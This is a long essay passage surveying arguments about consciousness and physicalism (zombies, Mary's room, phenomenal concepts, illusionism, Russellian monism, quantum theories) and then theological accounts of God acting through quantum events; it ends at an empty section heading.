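Premise 3 is the least controversial, because physicalists hold that the physical facts settle everything else. To use Saul Kripke's image, if zombies are possible, God still had work to do after creating the physical universe.

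In premise 1, "conceivable" means that nobody could rule the idea out by reasoning alone, however well they reasoned. Someone who knows little mathematics may think she can conceive of π being a ratio of two whole numbers, but a proof shows that it can't be. Dennett suspects that zombies also only seem conceivable. He thinks that people who claim to conceive of them haven't imagined them thoroughly enough, because he takes consciousness to be a huge collection of abilities to handle information, all of which a zombie would have.

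Chalmers supports premise 1 by imagining tiny people with phones doing the work of the neurons in someone's head. It seems an open question whether anything would feel pain when that head said "ouch". He asks why, if the question is open for tiny people, it should not also be open for neurons. Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, can reply that the head would be conscious, however odd that seems. But they then have to show that reasoning alone rules out the alternative.

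Premise 2 moves from what people can conceive to what is possible, and water seems to be a counterexample. Nobody could have ruled out by reasoning alone that water is something other than H₂O. But most philosophers agree with Kripke that, since water is H₂O, it could not have been anything else. Brian Loar and many other physicalists likewise say that pain could not exist without the right physical state, or that state without pain, even though no one can discover this by reasoning alone.

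Chalmers answers that someone who conceives of water without H₂O has a real possibility in mind and merely misdescribes it. There could be a world whose lakes contain a different liquid that looks and tastes like water. That liquid would not be water, but if our own lakes turned out to contain it, we would conclude that water is not H₂O. He thinks that whatever is conceivable corresponds to some possible world in this way. In the case of pain, he adds, there is nothing to misdescribe. A liquid can seem like water without being water, but anything that feels like pain is pain. (The possible world might still differ from ours in some hidden nature of matter that physics doesn't describe, a loophole that Russellian monists use.)

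This deals with water, but it doesn't prove that every conceivable situation corresponds to a possible world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zombies* cites a 2017 argument by Campbell, Copeland and Deng that every conceivability argument has a mirror argument, which supporters of the original can't reject without undermining their own argument. A mirror of the zombie argument might start from the claim that we can conceive of the physical facts *necessitating* consciousness. By the principle behind premise 2, it is possible that they do. In the usual logic of necessity, whatever is possibly necessary is necessary, so zombies are impossible. The two arguments can't both be sound, so Chalmers needs a reason to think that ideal reasoning would rule out the mirror argument's starting claim but not zombies.

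A physicalist who accepts that zombies are conceivable but denies that this makes them possible also has to explain why they remain conceivable even to people who know a lot of neuroscience.

### New concepts for old facts

The most popular physicalist answer to this question also explains what Mary learns. Suppose that John, who is in Amsterdam, knows that John is in Amsterdam but has forgotten that he is John and thinks he is in Venice. When he finds out where *he* is, he gains new knowledge, but of a fact he already knew in another way.

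Similarly, in her room Mary knew all about the brain state that people are in when they see red. Once she sees red herself, she can think of the same state as *this* feeling. Philosophers call this way of thinking a phenomenal concept, and they disagree about how it works. Loar compares it to recognising a cactus as "one of those" without knowing any botany. David Papineau thinks the concept contains the experience, much as quotation marks contain a word. Others think it works like "now" or "I".

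In each version, phenomenal concepts have no logical connection with physical ones. *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy* explains that however much someone learns about the brain, she can still think that a given feeling might be absent. She would find zombies conceivable even if physicalism were true, so the fact that she can conceive of them is no evidence against physicalism.

Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, argues that no version of the phenomenal concept strategy can succeed. Let C be the features of our concepts that the strategy uses to explain why physics seems to leave out experience. Either we can conceive of physical duplicates of ourselves that lack C or we can't.

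- **If we can,** physics does not explain why we have C, just as it does not explain why we are conscious. The strategy has exchanged one gap for another.
- **If we can't,** zombies have C too. But zombies don't share our situation, because we have real knowledge about our experiences and they have no experiences to know about. So C does not explain our situation.

Chalmers illustrates the second case with Zombie Mary, Mary's zombie twin. When she leaves her black-and-white room, she becomes able to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But she doesn't learn what it is like to see red, since for her it isn't like anything. If she has the same concepts as Mary in every respect that physics can explain, those concepts can't be what gives Mary her knowledge. His argument requires only that zombies be conceivable, which most defenders of phenomenal concepts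 accept.

Katalin Balog replies that zombies share our situation. She suggests that when a zombie says "I am conscious", the word "conscious" refers to one of its brain states, so what it says is true. Chalmers finds this implausible. He imagines two zombies arguing about whether they are conscious in some sense beyond the workings of their brains, and the one who denies it seems to be right. He allows that we might conceive of creatures with some substitute for consciousness that they know just as well as we know ours. But when people think of zombies, they have in mind creatures with no inner life, not just a different one.

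In a 2023 paper, Murillo-Lara objects that zombies are the wrong test because they lack a kind of mental state that we have. If sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, zombies could never share it, whatever their concepts were like. This weakens the second half of the dilemma, because explaining the concepts need not mean explaining everything that goes with them. The objection still leaves the missing mental state without a physical explanation.

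A physicalist can also accept the first half and say that phenomenal concepts are physical even though no one can derive them from physics. Chalmers considers this his opponents' most reasonable response. But he points out that it assumes something can be physical without being derivable from physics, and if physicalists are entitled to assume that about concepts, they could have said it about pain in the first place. He seems to be right. The theory of phenomenal concepts may correctly describe how Mary thinks, and it shows physicalists what they could say about zombies, but it gives a neutral person little independent reason to agree with them.

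The theory also implies that people can't know the whole nature of their qualia just by having them. If a pain is a pattern of activity in the brain, feeling it doesn't reveal its whole nature, because people can't discover that pattern by paying attention to the pain.

### Illusionism

Chalmers notes that phenomenal concepts might at least explain why people *believe* that physics leaves something out. He thinks such an explanation is more useful to physicalists who deny that physics leaves anything out. Illusionists, the most radical of these, try to explain why people believe in qualia without assuming that qualia exist.

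*Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish 2016) compares the options for explaining qualia to those of a scientist who sees someone apparently move objects by thought. The scientist could revise physics, explain the feat by known forces, or look for the trick. Frankish recommends looking for the trick. On this view, when a woman sees a tomato, her visual system goes into a complicated physical state that affects her attention, memory and mood. Introspection gives her only a crude, distorted representation of all this, as a single simple quality that none of her states actually has.

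He borrows an illustration from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. The Penrose triangle is a solid figure that people can draw but not build. Richard Gregory made an ungainly object that looks exactly like one from a single angle. Humphrey thinks a brain state can likewise look unremarkable from outside but seem magical to introspection.

Frankish argues that if people's beliefs about something, such as UFOs, have causes unconnected with the thing itself, we have reason to doubt that it exists. Most dualists accept that physical causes fully explain what people say about their experiences, and a zombie would insist just as firmly that it was conscious. This is a serious problem for non-physical qualia, but not for physicalists who think that a pain is a brain state, because the pain then causes the belief that it hurts. Frankish's argument against these physicalists is that qualia resist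 physical explanation and are detectable only from the inside, and that the simplest explanation of something so peculiar is that it is illusory.

The usual objection to calling consciousness an illusion is that the illusion would itself be a conscious experience. A straight stick can look bent in water, but if someone seems to herself to be in pain, she is in pain. In John Searle's words, where consciousness is concerned, "the existence of the appearance is the reality."

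Frankish replies that "seems" has two meanings here. Seeming to have a pain can mean having an experience that feels like pain, and in that sense there is no illusion without experience. But he means that the brain *represents* itself as having a state with a painful quality, and a representation need not have the quality it represents. For example, a theatregoer may say that King Lear's anguish was heartbreaking, although nobody on stage was in anguish.

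This defeats the charge that illusionists contradict themselves. But it doesn't explain why the representation is so convincing, or how it can represent a felt quality if nothing has ever had one. Frankish calls explaining the appearance of consciousness the "illusion problem" and accepts that nobody has solved it. He suggests that the concept of a particular quale might combine a general theory about experience with the ability to recognise a certain brain state, much as a guest at a séance might refer to "that kind of ectoplasm".

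Other critics say that the existence of experience is part of what a theory has to explain, not a theory itself. Frankish answers that people could rule out error about their qualia only if they were acquainted with them without any causal process in between, because causal processes can go wrong. Even then, to think about the qualia, remember them or mention them, people would have to represent them, and those representations could be mistaken. This is a good argument that nobody's reports of experience are infallible, but it doesn't follow that all such reports could be wrong about whether anything feels like anything.

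In his 2025 revision, Tye finds illusionism hard to take seriously because hardly anything is more obvious than that people have experiences. He adds that a theory of introspection explaining why illusionism seems absurd would help illusionists, and that François Kammerer proposed one in 2021. *Is Realism about Consciousness Compatible with a Scientifically Respectable World View?*, a response to Frankish, praises his defence of illusionism as rigorous, but its author is inclined to think the view is obviously false and somehow self-defeating. In *What Is at Stake in Illusionism?*, Tartaglia worries that physicalist illusionism undermines the evidence for physics, presumably because people learn about the physical world through experience.

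### Whether modest qualia are a stable middle ground

Many physicalists prefer what Frankish calls weak illusionism. They say that qualia are real and physical, and that introspection misleads people only by making them seem private, indescribable and independent of everything else. Frankish defends strong illusionism, on which nothing has felt qualities at all. The replies differ in what they keep:

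| Reply | What happens to qualia | The sense of "qualia" for which physicalism has room |
|---|---|---|
| Ability reply | Kept | How experiences feel, provided that knowing this is a set of skills |
| Phenomenal concepts | Kept, as physical properties | How experiences feel, provided that having them does not reveal their whole nature |
| Weak illusionism | Kept, without the strong features | Felt qualities that only seem private and indescribable |
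| Strong illusionism | Replaced by the physical causes of the illusion | Whatever makes people judge that experiences have felt qualities |

Frankish argues that weak illusionism is unstable. Without privacy, indescribability and the other features that weak illusionists deny, it is unclear what remains for a physicalist to call a felt quality. If it is only the property that leads people to judge that their experiences have a feel, strong illusionists believe in it too. If it is more than that, the physicalist has to say what it is and how it could be physical. Tartaglia agrees that there is no middle ground, although he rejects physicalism.

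Representationalists point out that when someone looks at a red patch and then tries to attend to her experience instead, she finds only the redness and roundness of the patch. Tye concludes that the way an experience feels is part of how it represents the world, rather than a quality of the experience itself. If he is right, physicalists can hope to explain how experiences feel by explaining representation.

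Ned Block tested this idea in 1990 with a story about Inverted Earth, where the sky is yellow and everything else has the opposite of its usual colour. Scientists take a man there in his sleep and fit him with lenses that reverse colours, so the sky looks to him just as it did at home. After enough years there, Block argues, his experience represents the sky as yellow but still feels the way seeing blue always did. If so, the feel of an experience is not what it represents. Representationalists can answer that his visual states still represent blue because evolution designed them to detect it. But then the feel of experience depends, surprisingly, on evolutionary history, and an exact copy of the man that formed by chance in a swamp would have no experiences at all.

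Frankish objects that such theories explain why people would judge that their experiences have felt qualities, but not why the experiences have them. A representationalist can reply that there is nothing more to explain. The two sides may then agree about everything in the brain and disagree only about whether any of it should be called "qualia".

Illusionists also want to keep ordinary talk about experience. *Phenomenal Consciousness*, which defends illusionism, says that people are not unfeeling and need to give up only the philosophers' notions. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that those notions are clear enough to deny. He observes that philosophers define "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" in terms of one another. Pointing to an example, such as the taste of a lemon, avoids this circularity, but a dualist, a representationalist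 and an illusionist can all taste the lemon and still disagree about whether the sourness is a quality of the experience, a property that the experience represents the lemon as having, or something that only seems to be there.

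## Wider meanings of "physical" that include experience

Physicalists mostly answer the arguments about Mary and zombies with claims about what qualia are. Another way to fit experience into a physical world is to widen the meaning of "physical". If the word covers more than physicists have described, felt experience might be physical, and Mary might not have learnt every physical fact in her black-and-white room.

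### Hempel's dilemma

The obvious definition of a physical property is one that physics mentions. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel asked which physics this meant. Physicists in the eighteenth century wrote about caloric fluid, a substance that was supposed to carry heat, and physicists will presumably revise today's theories too. Daniel Stoljar, in *Hempel's Dilemma*, sets out the problem as an argument:

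1. If physical properties are by definition those in current physics, physicalism is false, because current physics is incomplete.
2. If they are by definition those in an ideal, finished physics, nobody knows what physicalism says, because nobody knows what that physics will contain.
3. They are by definition one or the other.
4. So either physicalism is false or we don't know what it says.

Defining "physical" by the finished physics would also make it too easy to reconcile physicalism with qualia. Experience might turn out to be a basic property of matter in that physics, alongside mass and charge. Physicalism would then be true, but in a universe much like the one dualists describe. The argument about Mary would also be hard to judge. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that it is hard to say whether someone who knew all of the finished physics would know what seeing blue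 is like.

Stoljar rejects step 3. Medieval physicists believed that someone who throws a stone gives it impetus, which keeps it moving until its weight and the air wear the impetus away. Nothing has impetus, so neither current physics nor a true final physics includes it. But impetus is still a physical property, because it belongs to the right kind of theory.

This defeats the dilemma as stated, but leaves open what makes a theory physical. One proposal is that nothing fundamentally mental counts as physical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a world's basic properties could be both mental and physical, and that a definition shouldn't rule this out. Another proposal is that physical theories describe things only in terms of mathematics, causes and laws. Whether experience is physical then depends on whether such terms can capture it.

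### Properties of theories and properties of objects

Stoljar distinguishes two conceptions of a physical property. On the theory-based conception, a property is physical if physical theory describes it. On the object-based conception, a property is physical if it is the sort of property that ordinary physical objects (such as rocks and planets) and their constituents have.

The theory-based and object-based conceptions of the physical may not cover the same properties. Physicists describe an electron's charge by what it does, such as repelling other electrons and attracting protons. If the electron also has some underlying nature that explains why it does these things, that nature is physical on the object-based conception but not on the theory-based one.

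Stoljar (2001), in *Two Conceptions of the Physical*, applies this to four claims that cannot all be true:

1. If physicalism is true, someone who knew all the physical facts could work out everything else by reasoning alone.
2. Nobody could do that.
3. If physicalism is false, experiences have no effects.
4. Experiences have effects.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that physicalism is false, and with claim 3 they imply that experiences have no effects, which contradicts claim 4. Stoljar answers that claims 2 and 3 seem plausible together only because "physical" changes its meaning between them. If "physical" means what physical theory describes, claim 2 is plausible, because Mary knew all of that and still didn't know what red looks like. But then claim 3 fails, because experience might be a property of physical objects that physical theory doesn't describe, and could still have effects. If "physical"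 covers the whole nature of physical objects, claim 3 is plausible but claim 2 isn't, because Mary's books may have left out some of the physical facts.

### Russellian monism

The most developed theory along these lines takes its name from Bertrand Russell, who held that physics gives us equations for how things change but doesn't tell us what it is that changes. A book of chess rules likewise explains how a bishop moves but not whether it is made of wood or ivory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russellian Monism* identifies three main claims:

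- Physics describes only the structure of the world in space and time, and how that structure changes.
- Other properties, called quiddities, underlie the structure.
- Quiddities are relevant to consciousness, and many Russellian monists think they make it up, at least in part.

Some philosophers reject quiddities and think that the world consists only of structure. Russellian monists find it hard to believe that relations could exist without things that stand in them, but no experiment could decide the matter, since instruments respond only to what things do.

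The physicist Arthur Eddington argued for the third claim in 1928. Scientists know atoms only through instrument readings, which reveal nothing about what lies behind them. But we each also know from the inside that what lies behind the readings of our own brains includes consciousness. Eddington thought it "rather silly" to assume that atoms have a nature inconsistent with thought and then to wonder where thought comes from. This is a good reply to anyone who claims to know that matter excludes experience. But brains are very unusual matter, so they are a poor basis for conclusions about other matter, such as rocks.

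Russellian monists disagree about what quiddities are. Panpsychists think quiddities are experiences, though perhaps nothing like ours. Panprotopsychists think that a single quiddity feels like nothing, but that quiddities can make up an experience when arranged in the right way. Both can grant that a creature that shared only our structure might feel nothing. But they deny that it would be a full physical duplicate of us, because it might lack our quiddities.

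They also hope to explain how experience can have effects. If a quiddity underlies an electron's charge, it is involved whenever the electron repels another. No particle has to depart from the known laws, so Carroll's argument against strong emergence does not apply.

Robert Howell objected in 2015 that a different quiddity could have underlain the same charge. The electron would have behaved in exactly the same way, so its actual quiddity seems to be "just along for the causal ride". Torin Alter and Sam Coleman reply that a cause doesn't have to be the only thing that could have produced the effect. They are right. A wooden chess bishop holds its square even though an ivory one would hold it too. But the game goes the same way with either, and people who want their feelings to matter usually want them to matter because they are feelings.

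Philosophers have no widely accepted account of what a physical quiddity would be. Derk Pereboom suggests that one candidate is solidity in John Locke's sense, the property that stops two bodies from occupying the same place. But Mary could presumably have read all about solidity in her room, so it can't be what she was missing. If quiddities are to explain her ignorance, they must be properties that she couldn't fully understand from books, which makes it harder to say why they are physical.

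### Strawson on emergence

Strawson (2006), in *Realistic Monism*, argues that physicalists *have* to accept something like panpsychism. He thinks a "real physicalist" must start from the existence of experience, because nothing is more certain. He distinguishes this from "physicSalism", the view that the terms of physics can in principle capture the whole nature of reality. His argument runs roughly as follows:

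1. Experience is real, and every real, concrete thing is physical.
2. Suppose that physical things are, in their basic nature, wholly non-experiential.
3. Then experience emerges when non-experiential things come together in the right way, as they do in brains.
4. Emergence is never brute. If one thing emerges from another, something about the other must account for it.
5. Nothing about wholly non-experiential things could account for experience.
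6. So the supposition in step 2 is false.

Liquidity illustrates step 4 of Strawson's argument. No single water molecule is liquid, but once we know that the molecules slide past one another instead of locking into a lattice, we can see why water flows. If emergence were brute, he says, it would be a miracle every time it happened. A dualist could answer that a basic law of nature might connect brains with experiences, and that basic laws are not miracles. But a physicalist can't easily say this, because such a law would add to the physical facts, so step 4 is fairly safe against the physicalists Strawson is addressing.

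Step 5 is more doubtful. Strawson supports it by comparing the emergence of experience to things with no size combining to make something that takes up space. He finds both absurd, and jokingly calls one of his arguments an appeal to the viscera. He also insists that the link between matter and experience must be intelligible "even to God", not necessarily to us. This strengthens step 4 but weakens step 5, because our failure to see a link is then poor evidence that there isn't one. Physicalists who believe in phenomenal concepts predict that people would fail to see the link even if experience were just brain activity.

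Panprotopsychists can also avoid the conclusion. They accept that something about matter must account for experience, but hold that this something need not itself be experience.

### The combination problem

Even if every particle in a woman's brain had some tiny experience, it would still be unclear why she should have one too. William James observed in 1890 that any group of conscious subjects could apparently exist without forming a further subject. For example, a hundred people in a room do not produce a hundred-and-first mind, however they arrange themselves. Philosophers call this difficulty the combination problem.

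Goff argues against Strawson in *Experiences Don't Sum* that if we can't see how small experiences could add up to a large one, the woman's experience emerges just as mysteriously from particles that feel something as from particles that feel nothing. Panpsychism would then be no improvement by Strawson's own standard in step 4. We also seem able to conceive of a new kind of zombie, whose particles each feel something while the whole creature feels nothing.

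One reply is that people are bad at noticing the parts of their experiences. A taste can seem simple even though it combines sweet, sour, salty, bitter and savoury elements, so the blueness of the sky might consist of many tiny experiences. This shows introspection doesn't rule out small experiences combining into larger ones, but the elements of a taste already belong to one person. Nobody has explained how the experiences of many subjects could become the experience of one.

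Some panpsychists start with the whole universe instead of its smallest parts, and hold that it has an experience. They then need to explain how such a universe gives rise to separate people who can't feel one another's headaches. Panprotopsychists have no tiny subjects to combine, but they have to explain how properties that feel like nothing make up a feeling. This is close to the problem ordinary physicalists started with.

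### Whether this is still physicalism

Strawson explains what he means by "physical" by pointing at samples, as someone might explain "gold" by pointing at a ring. His samples are tables, chairs and experiences, so experience counts as physical. He admits that, in our universe, his "physical" amounts to "real and concrete", and that his use of the word is therefore in a sense vacuous. He is happy for people to call his position "realistic monism" instead.

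Strawson disagrees with both dualists and most physicalists about more than the word "physical". He holds that there is fundamentally one kind of stuff, while dualists hold that there are two. Most physicalists think that the facts physicists describe, or could describe in similar terms, settle everything else. Strawson denies this, so he is not a physicalist in the theory-based sense.

Jessica Wilson holds that nothing physical is fundamentally mental, which would exclude panpsychism from physicalism by definition. Panprotopsychism meets this condition, and some of its supporters argue that it is a form of physicalism because the same quiddities underlie both experience and the rest of the physical world. Morris (2016), in *Russellian Physicalism, Bare Structure, and Swapped Inscrutables*, replies that quiddities could underlie both and still be specific to experience in a way that physicalists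 should probably reject. This worry can be understood by combining it with Howell's. If many other quiddities could have underlain charge equally well, but only the actual one could make up a feeling, then its special contribution seems to be to consciousness and not to physics.

### Quantum theories of consciousness

Some scientists look for experience in the processes that physics does describe. The mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see the truth of statements that no computer program could establish, so brains must do something that no program can imitate. He thinks this happens when wave functions collapse, and that gravity causes the collapse. He proposes that a superposition of two arrangements of matter lasts for about ħ/E, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and E is an energy that measures how much the gravitational fields of the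 two arrangements differ. An electron could therefore stay in superposition almost forever, but a cat for almost no time.

In the 1990s Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum superpositions collapse in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape, and that these collapses produce moments of experience. They linked these moments to brain rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which would require superpositions to last about 25 milliseconds.

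The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in the brain couldn't last nearly that long. In warm, wet brain tissue, collisions with molecules and the pull of nearby ions destroy a superposition through decoherence. He estimated that this takes about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule, which is 250 billion times too short. He estimated about 10⁻²⁰ seconds for a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing.

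Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had tested the wrong superposition. He assumed a separation of 24 nanometres, whereas the theory needs one only about as wide as an atomic nucleus. That correction is fair, but with it and others they obtained only 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is still at least 250 times too short. They reached 10 to 100 milliseconds only by supposing that gel and ordered water around the microtubules shield them from disturbance.

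Even if the timing worked, it would not explain why a collapse feels like anything, an objection Allori and Bricmont make to Penrose. The puzzle is how to get from an objective description to a subjective feeling, and quantum mechanics is an objective description. Mary could have learnt the time and probability of every collapse in every brain without learning what red looks like. Indeterminism doesn't help, because a 36% chance of an event explains the taste of coffee no better than a 100% chance does.

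In another group of theories, consciousness causes collapse instead of resulting from it. The physicist Eugene Wigner once held this view. Penrose objects to it with the example of a distant, lifeless planet whose weather depends on microscopic events. A probe photographs the planet and sends the picture to Earth. If only consciousness collapses wave functions, the planet has no definite weather until somebody looks at the picture.

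David Chalmers and Kelvin McQueen have tried to turn Wigner's idea into a precise theory. They first had to deal with the quantum Zeno effect, in which measuring a system often enough stops it from changing. If consciousness could never be in a superposition, it would act on the brain like a continuous measurement, and an unconscious person could never wake up. They suggest that superpositions of conscious states can exist briefly, and that they collapse faster the more the states differ. To measure the difference, they borrow from integrated information theory, which assigns each physical system an amount and a structure of consciousness. Experimenters could in principle test this by putting systems with different assigned amounts into superpositions and seeing how long the superpositions last.

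This gives consciousness a causal role, which few theories do. But it assumes that experiences exist and adds a law about their effects, so it doesn't explain any felt quality. It doesn't provide free will either. A person's consciousness would affect when their brain settled into one state, but the Born rule would still give the probability of each state.

### Macías on experience without effects

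Macías (2024), in *Freedom under Naturalistic Dualism*, accepts physicalism about causes but not about experience. On his view, the laws of physics determine everything that particles do, or the probabilities of what they do. He holds that consciousness arises from the brain and is more certainly real than anything else, but has no effects, a position called epiphenomenalism.

Macías thinks that freedom is real as part of experience. A woman deciding what to order considers what would happen if she ordered coffee or tea. The set of futures she has in mind is the scope of her freedom. To show that this isn't a fantasy, he borrows the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's idea of a demon that can calculate everything that follows from the laws of physics. If the demon knows the state of the whole universe except her brain, it can work out a future for each state her brain might be in. She orders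 coffee in some of these futures and tea in others. Physics still determines which one happens.

The demon could do the same for a thermostat by leaving out the thermostat's state. The calculation shows how much a part of the universe can affect, not that it has a choice. Macías would answer that only conscious beings have freedom, because only they can experience these futures as options. But since their experience has no effects, it doesn't let them do anything that an unconscious duplicate couldn't. In practice his account is compatibilism with an added claim about experience. He also holds, unusually, that a man made murderous by a brain tumour is as responsible as any other murderer, because we are horrified by the mind he has now, however he came to have it.

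In *Freedom under Naturalistic dualism*, a summary he posted on a discussion forum, Macías suggested replacing zombies with the demon. He argued that the demon could predict every movement of every particle and still not know whether anyone was conscious, so consciousness can't be physical. One reader objected that this begs the question, because it is obvious only to someone who already thinks consciousness plays no part in the physical process. If consciousness is related to neurons as a traffic jam is to cars, the demon could find it in the physical facts. The same reader called the view "the dualism of the gaps", by analogy with theologians who use God to explain whatever science hasn't explained yet. That is slightly unfair, since Macías does give a reason why science could never explain consciousness, but his reason is the same claim about the demon that the reader disputes.

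Frankish raises a more serious problem for non-physical qualia. If epiphenomenalism is true, qualia do not cause our reports of them. The taste of the woman's coffee would play no part in causing her to say that it tastes wonderful. Likewise, conscious experience would play no part in causing Macías's own statement that consciousness is immediately real.

An epiphenomenalist can reply that her report is still evidence because the same brain state causes both the taste and the words, just as a falling barometer is evidence of a storm although neither causes the other. But people trust barometers because they have checked them against storms, and nobody can check another person's reports against her experiences. Macías himself notes that research on how the brain produces consciousness relies heavily on trusting such reports. Having the experience herself may not put the woman in a better position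 to check, because her memory of this morning's coffee is a brain state that, on this view, the taste did nothing to produce.

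## God's action in a world that obeys physical law

A God who made the universe and then left it to run by its own laws would be compatible with almost any physics. But most Jews, Christians and Muslims believe God also does particular things, such as healing a sick person. If the laws of physics and the state of the patient's body settle whether she will recover, it seems God could heal her only by breaking a law. Since the 1950s some theologians, several of them former physicists, have tried to show that God can change what happens without breaking any laws.

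### Acting without intervening

In 1961 the theologian Langdon Gilkey complained that his colleagues still spoke of God's mighty acts but no longer believed that God had performed them. According to Robert Russell (2009), in *Quantum Physics and the Theology of Non-Interventionist Objective Divine Action*, theologians seemed to have to choose between two views. Conservatives held that God changes the course of events by intervening in nature, while liberals held that God acts in the same way in every event and that some events are special only because believers find meaning in them.

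Russell, a physicist and theologian, wants a third option, which he calls "non-interventionist objective divine action". God's action is objective if the event would not have happened just as it did without God doing something distinctive. It is non-interventionist if it doesn't violate or suspend the laws of nature. Russell thinks an action can be both only if nature is indeterministic, so that some events lack a sufficient natural cause.

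William Pollard, a physicist on the Manhattan Project and an Episcopal priest, had already argued in his 1958 book *Chance and Providence* that God's will is at work in every quantum event. In 1988 the Vatican Observatory and the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences, which Russell founded, began a 15-year series of conferences and books on divine action. More than 50 scientists, philosophers and theologians contributed, and nearly all wanted to explain divine action without appealing to intervention.

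Their reasons were mostly theological. Several thought it inconsistent for God to both uphold the laws of nature and override them. George Ellis asked why a God who would suspend the laws to turn water into wine would not do so to prevent Auschwitz.

### Choosing the outcomes of quantum events

Russell assumes that wave functions really collapse and that nothing in nature determines the result. In his view, when a radioactive atom could decay or not, nature supplies the possibilities and God makes one of them actual. God exerts no force on the particles, so there is no extra force for an instrument to detect. Russell denies that this is a "God of the gaps" argument, because he relies on what quantum mechanics implies if his interpretation is correct.

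That condition is doubtful, because the de Broglie–Bohm and many-worlds theories have no such opening. *Some Worlds of Quantum Theory* warns theologians that quantum indeterminism is "very questionable". It adds that some collapse theories describe collapse in such physical detail that they may leave God little to do. *David Bohm and Quantum Theology* (Peters and Peterson, 2025) asks whether theologians should wait to see which interpretation prevails or work out what each would imply. Russell takes the second course and presents his view as a hypothesis. This is reasonable, but his reconciliation of physics with divine action then depends on his interpretation of quantum mechanics being right.

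Saunders (2000), in *Does God Cheat at Dice?*, argues that appeals to quantum mechanics are too vague until theologians say what God does to a quantum system. He considers four possibilities:

| What God might do | Saunders's main objection |
|---|---|
| Add a new possibility to the wave function between measurements | This breaks the Schrödinger equation, and the result would still be random |
| Make measurements | God could choose when to roll the dice, but not how they land |
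| Change the probabilities | It is unclear how God could do this without changing the wave function |
| Choose the outcome | The probabilities could then only summarise results, not govern each event |

Russell's proposal is the fourth. Saunders thinks it would make God deceptive, because God would choose every outcome while letting the probabilities look real. Wesley Wildman, summarising Saunders's later work, describes the problem as a conflict between non-interventionist divine action and the view that statistical laws govern each event. Russell replies that such laws would make nature deterministic, so critics are asking for something contradictory.

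I don't think this reply works. A law that gives an atom a 36% chance of decaying allows either outcome. But if God has already decided that the atom will decay, its chance of decaying seems to be 100%, and the law gave the wrong chance. Russell therefore has to read the Born rule as giving proportions over many events, not the chance of each one. If the rule does give the chance of each event, God's choice also violates causal closure, because something non-physical has changed the chance of a physical event.

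John Polkinghorne, a particle physicist who became an Anglican priest, objected that collapses happen only during measurements, so God could act only occasionally. Russell answers that any irreversible interaction can cause a collapse, even one between two microscopic systems, and that such interactions happen everywhere all the time.

In *What is "Intervention"?*, the philosopher Alvin Plantinga (2008) uses the theory of Ghirardi, Rimini and Weber to explain how God could act without breaking physical law. In this theory, wave functions collapse spontaneously, about ten million times a second for an everyday object. The theory gives no physical cause for where each collapse leaves the object, and Plantinga suggests that God is the cause. God would then be acting in the world constantly rather than intervening occasionally.

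### What the Born rule leaves for God to do

Experiments have confirmed the Born rule over enormous numbers of events. *Free Will in the Theory of Everything* (2017) points out that if further laws decide individual quantum events, those laws must still reproduce the Born rule's statistics. If God decides these events, God's choices must also match those statistics, at least in the events that physicists have counted.

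Suppose 10,000 people each have a cell in which a quantum event has a 50% chance of causing a harmful mutation. Under the Born rule, we should expect about 5,000 mutations, with a standard deviation of 50. God could spare any one person without being detected. But if God reduced everyone's risk to 48%, the expected total would fall to 4,800, which is four standard deviations below the prediction. Regularly favouring people who pray would also be detectable, because a researcher could count their mutations separately. As with Goff's million duplicates, the rule nearly fixes the totals without determining individual cases.

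Plantinga considers the objection that God's choices would leave a "statistical footprint". He replies that the exact combination of all the collapses in a given second is extremely improbable whatever causes it, and that nobody could say how the pattern would have differed without God. This is true of the exact combination, but every exact sequence of a thousand coin tosses is equally improbable, and a thousand heads in a row would still be good evidence that someone had tampered with the coin. God can avoid a footprint only by choosing outcomes in roughly the proportions that the Born rule predicts.

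The rule is much less restrictive for events that happen only once. A one-in-a-thousand event can happen once without contradicting any statistical law. Pollard thought of providence in terms of single events rather than repeated trials, and he explained the parting of the sea in Exodus as an extremely improbable combination of accidents.

Experts disagree about which miracles quantum mechanics allows. Bradley Monton, a philosopher of physics, told Plantinga that it allows the particles in a jar of water to all collapse into the positions they would have in wine. Other experts Plantinga consulted doubted this. Plantinga accepts that some miracles may be so improbable that they would be evidence against quantum mechanics if they happened.

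### Whether quantum events make a large enough difference

God's choice of a quantum outcome can heal someone only if that outcome has large-scale effects. Russell gives examples of small events with such effects. A Geiger counter clicks when one atom decays, an animal's eye can respond to a single photon, and one mutation can change an organism. He is especially interested in mutations, because through them God could guide evolution.

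Koperski (2020) argues in *Divine Action, Determinism, and the Laws of Nature* that the physics of large systems generally prevents quantum fluctuations from growing. In *Outstanding Issues with Robert Russell's NIODA Concerning Quantum Biology and Theistic Evolution*, Qureshi-Hurst and Bennett find the evidence that quantum events influence mutation and evolution ambiguous. Some amplification certainly occurs, since radiation from a decaying atom can damage DNA, but a mutation matters only in the right cell and the right circumstances. God could act through quantum events only where nature provided an amplifier, and no known amplifier could part a sea at a chosen moment.

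Without amplifiers, God would need a great deal of time. Saunders cites a calculation, from a 1997 column in *Nature*, that God would need about three million years to steer an asteroid into the Earth by quantum adjustments if it would otherwise just skim the atmosphere. Dinosaurs had existed for more than 150 million years when the asteroid that killed them struck, so Saunders is mistaken in adding that God would have had to start long before they evolved to kill them this way. Three million years would not be a problem for an eternal God who knew what was coming, but it would be a more serious one for a God who answers today's prayers in response to people's free choices.

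Saunders concludes that divine action through quantum events is scientifically and theologically "untenable". The philosopher of religion Thomas Tracy replies that this would follow only if quantum events were God's only or main way of acting, which none of the proposal's recent defenders believes. Tracy's correction is fair, but defenders must also explain how any other way of acting avoids breaking physical laws.

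### Whether God becomes the author of every harm

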